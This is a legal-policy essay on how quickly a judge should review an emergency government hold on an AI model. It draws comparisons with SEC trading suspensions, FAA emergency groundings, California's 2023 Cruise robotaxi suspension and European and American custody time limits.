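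Both groups' strongest arguments fit a law that follows the German approach, in which the regulator asks a judge first unless the danger is too urgent. A regulator that acted alone would have to explain to a judge, within a fixed number of hours, why the model was dangerous and why there was no time to ask first.

### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for AI companies, and limits on state AI laws in September. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

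Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that determines how far it would override state laws. The company did not announce any change to the rule that the government must go to court first.

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. The SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft and was the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before developers release an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which was a change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

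Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one, which the Democrats will control. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for comments on their text, so they could still add a deadline for a judge to rule. In California, the legislature would have to turn the report's recommendations into a bill, and the decision to sign it would probably fall to Newsom's successor, since Newsom's term also ends in January.

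## Fixed limits in American securities, aviation and driverless-car law

American law already sets time limits for some officials who can stop a business at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds a pilot or airline in an emergency, an independent board has five days to rule on a request to lift the order. California's suspension of permits held by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, in October 2023 is the closest of the three examples to a hold on an AI system, but it had no such limit.

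### Ten business days without trading

Under section 78l(k) of the U.S. Code, the SEC can suspend trading in a stock whenever it believes that the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It does not have to warn the company, give it a hearing or ask a court first. For example, unknown people were recommending shares in QMMM, a Hong Kong digital marketing company, on social media, apparently to push up the price. The SEC announced at the outset that it would suspend trading from 4:00 on Monday 29 September 2025 until 23:59 on Friday 10 October (*Trading Suspensions*, 2025).

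The SEC can act for longer in wider emergencies. It can change or suspend market rules for ten business days, and extend this to at most 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency still exists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a bill described in a U.S. House of Representatives report (2001) would have allowed up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances, but Congress later settled on 30. The SEC can also close the entire stock market for up to 90 days, but only if the President has said he does not disapprove. A law on AI holds could similarly set a short limit for holding one model and a longer limit, requiring more people's agreement, for a fault shared by many models.

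### Thirty-seven orders in a row

The limit on suspending trading in a single stock used to be ten calendar days, but for decades the SEC got around it by issuing a new order whenever the old one expired. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). The case concerned Canadian Javelin, which the SEC suspected of publishing misleading press releases. The SEC suspended trading in the company's shares on 29 November 1973 and kept renewing the suspension until 26 January 1975.

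Trading resumed for three months. On 29 April 1975 the SEC suspended it again because Canadian police were investigating alleged manipulation of the share price. This time the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders, which kept trading suspended until 2 May 1976.

Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 of the shares and had also bet on the price falling, challenged the orders and argued the case himself. A federal appeals court dismissed his first lawsuit in October 1975, after the SEC offered him a hearing. The hearing never took place, so Sloan sued again in April 1976. The SEC let its last order expire nine days later, then argued that the courts had too few facts to tell whether there was still a live dispute. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because even two consecutive orders would last only 20 days, too short a time for a court to rule before they expired.

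All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its power. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of them, held that ten days was the maximum for any single set of circumstances, however often the SEC reconsidered the matter. The same law allowed suspensions of up to 12 months, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the SEC could not avoid the hearing by adding short suspensions together. Rehnquist described the ten days as time to prepare other remedies, such as asking a court for an injunction. The SEC had argued that injunctions took time and evidence to obtain, but it had sought one against Canadian Javelin when the first suspensions began.

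The SEC's better argument was that Congress had known about the renewals. The SEC had renewed suspensions since 1944 and told a House subcommittee so in 1963, and a Senate committee expressly accepted the practice before Congress re-enacted the suspension power in 1964. Rehnquist thought a few statements in committee documents could not change the statute's meaning. Justice Harry Blackmun gave them more weight and would have allowed some renewals in a continuing emergency, for instance if the SEC could not warn investors about a suspected fraud within ten days.

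The Court did not rule out a second suspension if the SEC discovered a second, unrelated scheme. The SEC's lawyer tried to use this distinction by giving three reasons for the later series: the alleged manipulation, a change of management and the company's failure to file reports. Rehnquist doubted that each of the three could justify a suspension on its own, and pointed out that even if they could, 34 orders would still lack a separate reason.

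Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, explained why such excuses were hard to check. Nearly every public notice had contained only a standard sentence about the public interest. When the SEC agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong but did not tell him what they were. Brennan also mentioned a stock that the SEC had suspended for 13 years. He warned that the new rule would have no force unless the SEC stated its reasons. A ban on successive holds on AI systems will likewise work only if each order gives its grounds in enough detail for a court to compare them.

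*Sloan* interpreted one statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could still let an AI regulator renew a hold, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. But the decision suggests that if a law only states a maximum number of days, American courts may apply that limit to the whole dispute rather than to each order.

### A review that took four years

The SEC's ten-day limit guarantees that a suspension will end, but not that anyone will rule on whether it was justified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)* lets anyone harmed by a suspension ask the SEC to end it, but sets no deadline for the SEC to answer. The SEC also decides whether to hold a hearing.

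The SEC's *In the Matter of Nano Magic Inc* (2025) describes how slow a challenge to a trading suspension can be. The SEC suspended trading in shares of Nano Magic, a small maker of cleaning products, from 1 to 14 May 2020, when claims were circulating online that the company had a patent for a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus. The company said it had not made or approved these claims, and on 6 May it asked the SEC to end the suspension. It then asked twice for a ruling before 14 May, but the SEC did not rule by then, and the suspension ran its full length.

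More than a year later, the SEC acknowledged that the petition raised "significant merits and procedural issues" and asked for further arguments. In February 2022 Nano Magic asked a federal appeals court to order a decision. The court refused that June, partly because the SEC expected to decide "in the coming months". On 10 October 2024, more than four years after the petition was filed, the SEC cancelled the two-week suspension without giving reasons, treating it as if it had never existed.

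The company had meanwhile lost much more than two weeks' trading. The suspension ended an exemption that let brokers quote its shares without filing new paperwork, and the company needed nearly three years to find a firm willing to file it. Similarly, an AI developer's customers might sign contracts with a competitor during a ten-day hold, and that harm would continue after the hold ended.

Nano Magic also discovered that the SEC had relied on a false claim. The SEC's enforcement staff had told the commissioners that one of the company's directors sold shares at a profit during the suspicious promotion, but the seller was the director's brother. The staff argued that the suspension was still justified because the public had been misled. That may be right, but the company could have corrected the mistake at an early hearing if it had seen the evidence. The SEC did not name the director until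 April 2022.

An administrative law judge, who hears cases within an agency, refused to make the SEC pay Nano Magic's legal costs because the relevant law did not cover this kind of proceeding. But he said the case raised "serious questions" about how the SEC obtained suspensions, according to *SEC Escapes Atty Fee Bid After Rare In-House Loss* (Corso, 2025).

Going directly to court might be faster, but few courts could hold the required hearing and rule within ten business days. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reports that in June 2026 the SEC rejected another company's petition over a pandemic-era suspension. Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote separately that suspended companies can appeal to a federal appeals court without asking the SEC first. By statute, the court cannot pause a suspension until a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the SEC's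 action unlawful. The court must also judge the order on the information the SEC had when issuing it, so a company might struggle to introduce a correction like Nano Magic's.

### When somebody else continues the suspension

The SEC no longer issues 37 suspension orders in a row, but suspended companies can still lose access to the market for months. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) found that the SEC suspended trading in 14 Asian companies from September 2025 onwards, and that the stock exchanges followed nearly every suspension with their own halt. These halts have no fixed end. Nasdaq says trading will resume when the company has fully answered its questions. Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) reports that all 14 stocks were still halted in late April.

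QMMM's ten-business-day suspension therefore became a trading halt of almost nine months. In June 2026 Nasdaq announced that it would delist QMMM on the 24th unless the company appealed, and that the shares would stay halted during any appeal. Earlier that month, the SEC had approved a rule that lets Nasdaq delist a company after an SEC suspension (Anthony, *NASDAQ Enacts New Rule To Delist Companies Following An SEC Trading Suspension*). Nasdaq said in its proposal that it would use the rule even where it could not tell whether the company had taken part in the manipulation.

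Tejal Shah, a former SEC official now at the law firm Cooley, told Bloomberg Government that the timing suggested coordination between the SEC and the exchanges. The exchanges also have their own reasons to act, since they want investors to trust the stocks they list. Either way, *Sloan* limits only the SEC. In an AI case, a cloud provider or app store might keep a model offline after the regulator's hold had ended, especially if the regulator privately encouraged it. A legislature could forbid such encouragement, but forcing a private company to restore a service it distrusted would be harder.

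### Aviation: five days for an independent board

The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates that allow pilots to fly and airlines to operate. If the holder appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency best known for investigating crashes, the appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold. But if the FAA declares that safety requires immediate action, the order binds at once. Section 44709 of the federal transportation code then sets these limits:

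- The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency.
- The NTSB must answer within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the holder may fly again while the appeal continues.
- The NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

A pilot who received an order at 9 a.m. on a Monday would have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask for review. If she used all that time, the NTSB would have until the following Monday to rule. She could therefore be grounded for a week before anyone outside the FAA had considered the emergency. That is a little over twice the Czech maximum for holding a suspect.

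The 48-hour and five-day limits in the *AI Kill Switch Act* may come from aviation law. But the Act sends the request to the Secretary who issued the order, while aviation law sends it to a different agency. The Act also omits aviation law's 60-day limit on the full appeal.

Congress added the emergency review in 2000. Before that, pilots who disputed that there was an emergency had to ask a federal appeals court to intervene, and could wait up to 60 days for the NTSB to decide the appeal.

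These requests go to an administrative law judge at the NTSB, who must assume the FAA's factual allegations are true and ask whether, on those facts, letting the holder continue would probably endanger aviation safety. Both sides can submit written evidence on whether there is an emergency. But a pilot accused of flying drunk gains little at this stage by insisting he was sober. He has to make that argument at the full hearing, which the rules schedule within 30 days of the appeal.

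This makes a five-day ruling practical, because the judge does not have to hear witnesses or settle technical disputes. It also makes the request hard to win when the allegations are serious but wrong. If a judge reviewing an AI hold had assumed that the government's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak was true, Anthropic's tests of other models would have helped the company only if they counted as evidence about the urgency. A judge in a custody hearing would at least ask whether the evidence supported the suspicion.

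The NTSB is independent of the FAA, but its members lack the job security of federal judges, and President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The holder can challenge the NTSB's final decision in federal court, though possibly months after the grounding. The statute does not make the order lapse if the NTSB misses its five-day limit.

These deadlines do not apply to every aviation order. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the FAA prohibited flights of the Boeing 737 MAX. It did this directly rather than by suspending a certificate under section 44709, so the emergency review did not apply, and the prohibition lasted 20 months. Most people would now agree that the grounding was justified. Shutting down a widely used AI model would resemble grounding a fleet more than grounding one pilot, and the fixed limits applied to the pilot's case but not to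 the 737 MAX fleet.

### California stops Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that on the day after the accident, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the full video. A later investigation by a law firm Cruise had hired found that employees had tried to play the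 full video in meetings with regulators but had internet problems, and that they had not described the dragging aloud.

The suspension was narrower than a complete ban, since Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver inside, but it had no set length. The department told Cruise the conditions for getting its permits back and would itself decide whether Cruise had met them. Cruise could ask for an administrative hearing and could later have gone to court, but the department did not have to bring the case to a judge.

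No judge ruled on the suspension because Cruise did not challenge it. A lawsuit arguing that regulators had misunderstood a video would not have helped Cruise's efforts to persuade them that it was honest. Two days after the order, the company stopped running its driverless cars across the United States to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

A judge might still have asked why the order had to take effect without a prior hearing. It came 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the department said it had received the full video, and the cars had carried passengers throughout. The department could have answered that it needed those days to understand what had happened, and that every further day on the road was a risk. Under the German rule, though, the department would probably have had time to ask a judge first.

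The two grounds also called for different remedies. In early November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car move after the collision. A working update weakened the argument that the software was dangerous, but it could not show that Cruise would be truthful next time. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the national road safety regulator a false report of the accident, and agreed to pay $500,000. Although that was a different agency, the admission supports California's concern about Cruise's honesty. A judge confirming the suspension could have ruled on each ground separately and said what evidence would end the suspension.

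California never restored the driverless permits, so the formally temporary suspension lasted until Cruise's robotaxi business ended. The suspension was not the only cause. General Motors, Cruise's owner, cited the cost and growing competition when it stopped funding the business in December 2024.

In April 2025 the department proposed less drastic options, in rules that would let it limit the size of a company's fleet, or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. Under a separate state law, police have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These measures may let officials respond to a fault earlier and more narrowly, but neither sets a deadline for a judge to review an immediate suspension.

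### How long a business can wait for a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's or company's property without "due process of law". A licence to do business can count as property. Officials usually have to offer some kind of hearing before taking property, but the Supreme Court allows them to act first in an emergency. How soon they must then hold the hearing depends on the case.

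In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. The warehouse company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would stay in the same condition in cold storage for three months, long enough to hold a hearing. The Court held that the city could destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The owner could sue the officials afterwards and would win damages if the poultry had been good. The Court set no deadline for that lawsuit.

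This is the most permissive of the Court's decisions on the subject, and it depends on the owner being able to recover the loss. A developer would find that harder today, because American officials have broad protection from personal lawsuits and the government often cannot be sued for damages. Otherwise, the case for acting before a hearing is stronger for an AI hold than it was for the poultry, because a hold keeps the model intact until a judge rules, which is what the warehouse company had asked for with the poultry.

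The Court was less tolerant of delay in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained racehorses in New York. After one of his horses finished second in a race, a test found a drug in its system. Barchi denied knowing about the drug, and lie-detector testing supported him, but state officials suspended his licence for 15 days. The Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave them good reason to suspect him and the state had an interest in honest racing.

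The Court found the procedure after the suspension unconstitutional. New York law did not say when Barchi's hearing had to be held, and it gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. He could easily have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court required a prompt hearing and a prompt decision, since the state had little reason to delay once it had stopped him from working. Much the same happened to Nano Magic, because the SEC's suspension was short and the review began too late to shorten it.

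In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, the Court accepted a possible wait of 90 days. A federal grand jury had charged James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him from the bank without a prior hearing. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60.

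The Court weighed the harm that delay would do to Mallen, the government's reasons for the delay, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The suspension was unlikely to be baseless, because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found enough evidence to charge him. The Court also thought a careful decision could serve both Mallen and the public better than a rushed one.

An AI regulator could not easily rely on *Mallen* to justify 90 days without a ruling. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, no independent body had examined the evidence, and the harm to the company and its customers began within hours. If outside evaluators had tested the model and reported the danger, the government would have a better argument for a longer wait. *Barchi* is probably the closer precedent for a hold based only on the regulator's suspicion. It would cast doubt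 on a law that let the regulator act at once but set no date for a hearing.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* might survive such a challenge if the courts treated the Secretary's five-day reconsideration as a hearing, which is doubtful because the bill lets the Secretary refuse by not replying. The FRONTIER Act's fast agency hearing would be easier to defend. The Court did not require the government to go to a judge on its own initiative in any of these three cases, and it accepted hearings before officials in both *Barchi* and *Mallen*. Congress could therefore let an agency conduct the first review, and only when the developer asks for it, except where the stricter free-speech rules apply.

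## How far an AI system can be treated like a detained person

The table below compares the German and Czech custody rules with the suspensions and proposals in earlier sections. In every case, officials can stop something, or ask a court to stop it, before anyone has finally decided whether it is unlawful or dangerous.

| Case | Who orders the stop | When a judge is involved | How review begins | Time limit | If nobody rules in time |
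|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German police custody | Police | Before the arrest, or afterwards if urgent | Automatically | End of the day after the arrest | The police must release the suspect |
| Czech police custody | Police | Afterwards | Automatically | 48 hours, then 24 for the judge | The suspect has a ground for release |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | President of the data protection authority | Afterwards | Automatically before the authority's board, on application before a judge | 30 days for the board | The order is void from the start |
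| Grok in Ireland, 2024 | High Court, at the authority's request | Before | The authority must apply | None | The company may carry on |
| EU AI Act, national ban | Market surveillance authority | Afterwards | On application | Three months for other states to object, or 30 days for prohibited practices | The ban counts as justified |
| EU interim measures against a model | European Commission | Afterwards | On application | None | The order stands |
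| Two Claude models, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Afterwards | On application | None | The order stands |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | Afterwards | On application | Five days for the Secretary, none for the court | The Secretary's silence is a refusal |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Commerce Secretary | Afterwards | On application | 45 days | The order expires |
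| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the department's request | Before | The department must apply | None in press reports | The model stays online |
| US trading suspension | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Afterwards | On application | Ten business days | The suspension ends |
| Emergency grounding of a pilot or airline | Federal Aviation Administration | Afterwards, following an independent board | On application | Five days for the board | The grounding stands |
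| Cruise's robotaxis, 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Afterwards | On application | None | The suspension stands |

Only the custody rules require an authority that has already acted to take its decision to a judge. In Ireland and under Anthropic's draft, the authority must also go to court, but before it stops anything. In the other cases, a court examines the order only if somebody asks it to.

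A time limit doesn't always guarantee a review. The SEC's ten-day limit ensures that a suspension ends, but not that anyone checks whether it was justified. A grounded pilot should get an answer from an independent board within five days, but she stays grounded if the board is late.

### A hold ordered on a Friday evening

Suppose a regulator orders a hold on a Friday at 18:00. Under the German rule, its authority runs out at the end of Saturday, 30 hours later, so a judge has to be available on Saturday. Under the Czech rule, the regulator must get its file to the court by 18:00 on Sunday, and the judge must rule by 18:00 on Monday, 72 hours after the hold began. If the regulator delivered the file at 10:00 on Saturday, the ruling would be due by 10:00 on Sunday.

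The US Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 17:21 on Friday 12 June 2026. The German limit would have expired at the end of 13 June and the Czech one at 17:21 on Monday 15 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and no judge ruled on the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

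A hearing that weekend could have been useful. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the Friday, already contained the company's main argument, that other public models had the same level of ability. Anthropic promised more details within 24 hours, before the German limit would have expired.

A judge could also have asked for the results of earlier tests. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and a judge could have made them put it in writing.

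### Why custody limits are about two days

*A Comparative Study on Legislation and Practice Regarding Arrest* (McBride, 2021) compares how soon five European legal systems require the police to bring a suspect before a court. The normal limit is 24 hours in Denmark, France, and England and Wales, although all three allow extensions up to a total of 96 hours. The maximum is 47 hours and 59 minutes in Germany and 72 hours in Spain. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recommends a wait of preferably no more than 48 hours and notes that a much shorter one may often be enough.

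The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment in the Case of Brogan and Others* (1988) set Europe's outer limit on how long police can hold someone before taking them to a judge. Police in Northern Ireland had arrested four men in 1984 on suspicion of involvement in terrorism. The law allowed 48 hours of detention, which a government minister extended in each case. The shortest detention lasted four days and six hours, and the longest lasted six days and sixteen and a half hours. The police released all four men without charging them or taking them to a judge.

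The European Convention requires a "prompt" appearance before a judge. The French text uses *aussitôt*, which literally means "immediately". The Court accepted that terrorism cases can justify a longer wait, but it held by twelve votes to seven that even the shortest of these detentions was too long and that the aim of protecting the public could not excuse it.

The Court's four-day limit was partly a convention, because European human rights officials had accepted waits of up to four days since a Dutch case in 1966. The Court did not calculate the limit from how long police work takes.

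In the United States, the limit is 48 hours, including weekends. The U.S. Supreme Court set it by five votes to four in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). The Court had already required a "prompt" ruling on whether there was good reason for an arrest, but had not said how soon that meant, and prisoners across the country were suing over it. Riverside County, California, gave people arrested without a warrant a hearing within two days, not counting weekends or holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving.

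The majority wanted to allow for ordinary delays, such as moving suspects between buildings, completing paperwork and waiting for an arresting officer who is busy. It also wanted to let counties combine this ruling with the hearing on charges and bail. A lower court had found that the administrative work took no more than 36 hours. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued for 24 hours and wrote that he did not know how the majority had arrived at 48.

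A ruling within 48 hours can still come too late if the detainee proves that the delay was unreasonable, for instance because the police were using the time to look for evidence to justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government has to prove that an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance justified the delay.

Most of these practical reasons don't apply to an AI system. Nobody has to transport a model to court or fingerprint it, and the regulator can send the case file electronically as soon as it issues the order. If the time limit depended only on paperwork, it could be shorter for AI systems than for people. A regulator might want extra time to test the model, but under the American rule it should have had enough evidence before it acted.

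The reasons for reviewing a person's detention apply only partly to a hold on an AI system. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Case of McKay v. the United Kingdom* (2006) that an early hearing lets a judge detect ill-treatment, prevent the abuse of police powers and keep unjustified detention short. A company cannot be ill-treated in a cell, but officials can abuse their power over it. Critics of the June order, including the law firm Mishcon de Reya, questioned whether the order was neutral regulation. A judge who asked for the evidence within days could have helped to settle that doubt.

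### Lost revenue and lost liberty

A wrongly detained person loses time they cannot get back, while a company whose AI system is wrongly held mostly loses money. The European Court of Human Rights puts the right to liberty in the first rank of human rights, alongside the right to life and the ban on torture, and does not rank a company's revenue so highly. A legislature could therefore reasonably give a judge longer to review a hold on an AI system than to review an arrest.

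However, loss of income is one reason for a quick hearing even when the detainee is a person. In *Riverside*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that a mistaken detention can make suspects lose their jobs and income and harm their families. American aviation law also gives an airline the same five-day review as a pilot, so short limits are not only for people. And the argument that money can be repaid is weak if the law gives the company no right to compensation.

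The harm from a hold also depends on how long people have been using the system. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, found it unlikely that the June order did much harm to large businesses, because most had not yet built Fable into their products. Forrester warned that the next suspension might not come so soon after a model's release. A two-week limit might be tolerable for a new model, but not for one that has been running a company's customer service for a year.

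Public safety can also be a reason to treat an AI system more strictly than a suspect. If a judge mistakenly releases a dangerous model, it could hurt thousands of people, while a dangerous suspect might hurt several. This is a good reason to let the regulator act in an emergency before a hearing. It is a weaker reason to delay the hearing, because the model stays offline until the judge rules. The possible harm matters more to how certain a judge should be before lifting the hold.

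### Hospitals and other users

Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Hardly any of them would be parties to a case between the company and the regulator, but a hospital that relied on the model might suffer more from a hold than the company would.

An arrest also affects people who are not parties, such as the suspect's children or employer, and some countries give them a role. According to McBride, suspects in France can have the police inform a relative and their employer, normally within three hours. In Spain, a detainee's spouse, parents, children or siblings can ask a judge to examine the detention, and so can the national ombudsman.

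Similar rules would work for an AI hold. They could require the regulator to tell the main business customers within hours, and let a hospital ask the judge for an exemption without showing that the whole hold was wrong. Exemptions should often be practical, because a developer usually knows which organisations have contracts with it, even if it cannot check each user's nationality.

A judge can hear from a suspect's family in a few minutes, but a hold on an AI system may affect 10,000 companies, too many to hear from in a weekend. Short written statements would help, or a public lawyer could speak for users as a group. Some users, such as a bank that feared an attack by the suspended model, would want the hold to continue.

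### What a judge can decide in hours

A full evaluation of an advanced model takes much longer than a custody hearing. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models for security risks, under which developers could volunteer for government checks lasting up to a month before release. A judge cannot establish over a weekend whether a model is safe if specialists may need a month to check it.

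Judges may also struggle with the science. A 2001 study by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be capable of being tested and proved wrong. Even fewer may have training in AI. But the survey is 25 years old and did not test how well judges decide with an expert's help.

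A judge reviewing a hold would decide whether the suspicion was strong enough for the hold to continue. The judge would not have to decide whether the model was safe, just as a custody judge does not decide whether the suspect is guilty. McBride notes that a court deciding on further detention must check that the evidence is reliable.

In the Fable case, a judge could have asked whether anyone besides Amazon had reproduced the jailbreak, whether it worked on the version customers were using, and whether it had led to an attack. The judge would need clear answers from engineers more than an understanding of machine learning. If the regulator could not answer these questions after three days, the judge would have good reason to doubt the hold.

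The first ruling can also be limited to whether the detention is lawful. Mark McKay was arrested at 22:00 on Saturday 6 January 2001 for robbing a petrol station in Northern Ireland, and appeared before a magistrate at 10:00 on Monday. The magistrate could check whether the detention was lawful but had no power to grant bail. McKay got bail from the High Court the next day. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the automatic first hearing did not have to cover bail.

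An AI law could divide the work in the same way. A duty judge would decide within 72 hours whether there was enough suspicion, and a specialist court would decide a few days later whether the model could return with restrictions. But a model might then stay completely offline for those extra days when switching off one function would have been enough. If the narrower measure is obvious, the duty judge should be able to order it at once.

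A judge who does not understand the evidence may still simply trust the regulator. A short deadline makes this more likely because the developer has less time to find mistakes. This is partly why the first confirmation should last only a few weeks.

### Secret evidence

Before *Brogan*, official reviewers of Britain's terrorism laws had rejected letting courts decide on longer detention, because the decisions relied on sensitive information that the authorities could not show to detainees or their lawyers. A regulator could make the same argument about a working jailbreak, or about a spy's report that a foreign group had obtained a model.

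The European Court did not think that secrecy justified leaving judges out, and suggested that the authorities could take procedural precautions instead. According to a debate in the UK Parliament, the government was still considering afterwards whether it could introduce "a judicial element". The government first relied on the Convention's exception for national emergencies to keep the old system. Since the Terrorism Act 2000, however, judges have decided on extended detention in terrorism cases, so it proved possible for them to review secret evidence.

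American judges also examine secret evidence under a deadline. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court for one within seven days. That court has secure facilities and staff who can handle classified material.

The harder problem is fairness to the developer, which cannot answer evidence it has not seen. In some British cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party, but normally cannot discuss the material with that party. This arrangement might work better in AI cases than in terrorism cases, because a technical claim can sometimes be separated from its source. The government could show Anthropic's engineers the prompts that broke a safeguard without revealing who found them.

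### Partial restrictions

A regulator can switch off one function of a model and leave the rest running, while an arrest confines the whole person. This makes a complete shutdown harder to justify than an arrest, because there are more alternatives to it.

The difference between an AI system and a detained person is smaller after the first hearing. Courts can release a suspect on bail with a curfew or a travel ban, and a usage cap on a model is a similar condition.

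A restriction can also be so severe that it amounts to detention. The European Court treats full house arrest as a deprivation of liberty, but not a night-time home curfew. The equivalent for AI would be to apply the full deadline whenever a restriction makes the system useless in practice. Otherwise, a regulator could cap a model at one question a day and claim it had never suspended the model.

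The same rule would have covered the June order, which was written as a partial restriction but took the models away from everyone. A law could allow more time to review a restriction that is partial in effect, such as a ban on one risky function, because it harms fewer people during the review.

### Downloaded weights

The comparison with detention works worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An arrest takes the suspect off the street, but a hold on an open-weight model could leave thousands of copies in use. Even if the hold stops the developer's own service and makes websites remove the files, people who have already saved a copy can still run it offline on their own computers.

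A hold may still have some effect. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a cloud company that a regulator can order to stop offering them. But a well-funded attacker can buy the hardware and a small clinic probably can't, so the hold would restrict lawful users more than the people it was aimed at.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

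Timing matters more for these models than for any others. In the first hour after release, an immediate order could prevent most of the copying, which no later ruling could undo. This is a strong argument for letting the regulator act before going to court. Six months after release, most people who want a copy will have one, so there is much less to gain from acting without a judge.

The availability of one model can also weaken the case for holding another. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit as Fable. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If attackers can download a model with the same dangerous ability, a judge should ask what harm taking Fable offline would prevent.

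### What courts would need

A ruling within days requires a judge who is on call at weekends. After *Riverside*, Santa Clara County, also in California, put all 80 of its judges on a rota that covered nights and weekends. People arrested there without a warrant for serious crimes got a ruling within 24 hours, and often within 8 or 12. The judge decided from written documents, without a full hearing. Hearings can also be held remotely. Spanish law, for example, lets suspects arrested at sea appear before a judge by video link from the ship.

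AI holds would be far rarer than arrests, so a country might need only a handful of judges with some technical training. In 2002 Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, proposed a similar small group of specially trained magistrates for bail in Northern Ireland. He did not repeat the proposal two years later because armed groups might threaten the magistrates. That risk is probably much lower in a dispute with a software company. However, a small group might come to know the regulator's lawyers too well, so the judges should rotate.

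The judge would also need an expert who does not work for either side. American federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but they rarely do, and finding one could take longer than the hearing. Many AI specialists have worked for, own shares in or receive research money from a large developer. The court should therefore keep a list of experts it has already checked for conflicts of interest. The expert could spend a day trying to reproduce the alleged fault, then tell the judge how certain the result was.

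This would be much easier if every regulator used the same form of evidence file. In England, the police keep a custody record for each detainee, which the detainee's lawyer can inspect soon after arriving at the station. A file for an AI hold could contain:

- the exact version of the model, and what the regulator has restricted;
- the prompts and answers that caused the alarm;
- who has reproduced the problem, and in how many attempts;
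- results from similar models that remain available;
- the milder measures that the regulator considered, and why they would not work;
- any test results in the developer's favour.

For jailbreaks, the file could use the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies, but a loss of control over an AI agent would need a different scale. Pre-release tests of the model would also save time, because the expert would only have to examine what had changed since then.

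Finally, the judge needs reliable records of what the model did. Anthropic says it is creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks, so it could probably supply records on a Sunday. A small company might not be able to, and the judge could consider that when scheduling the hearing.

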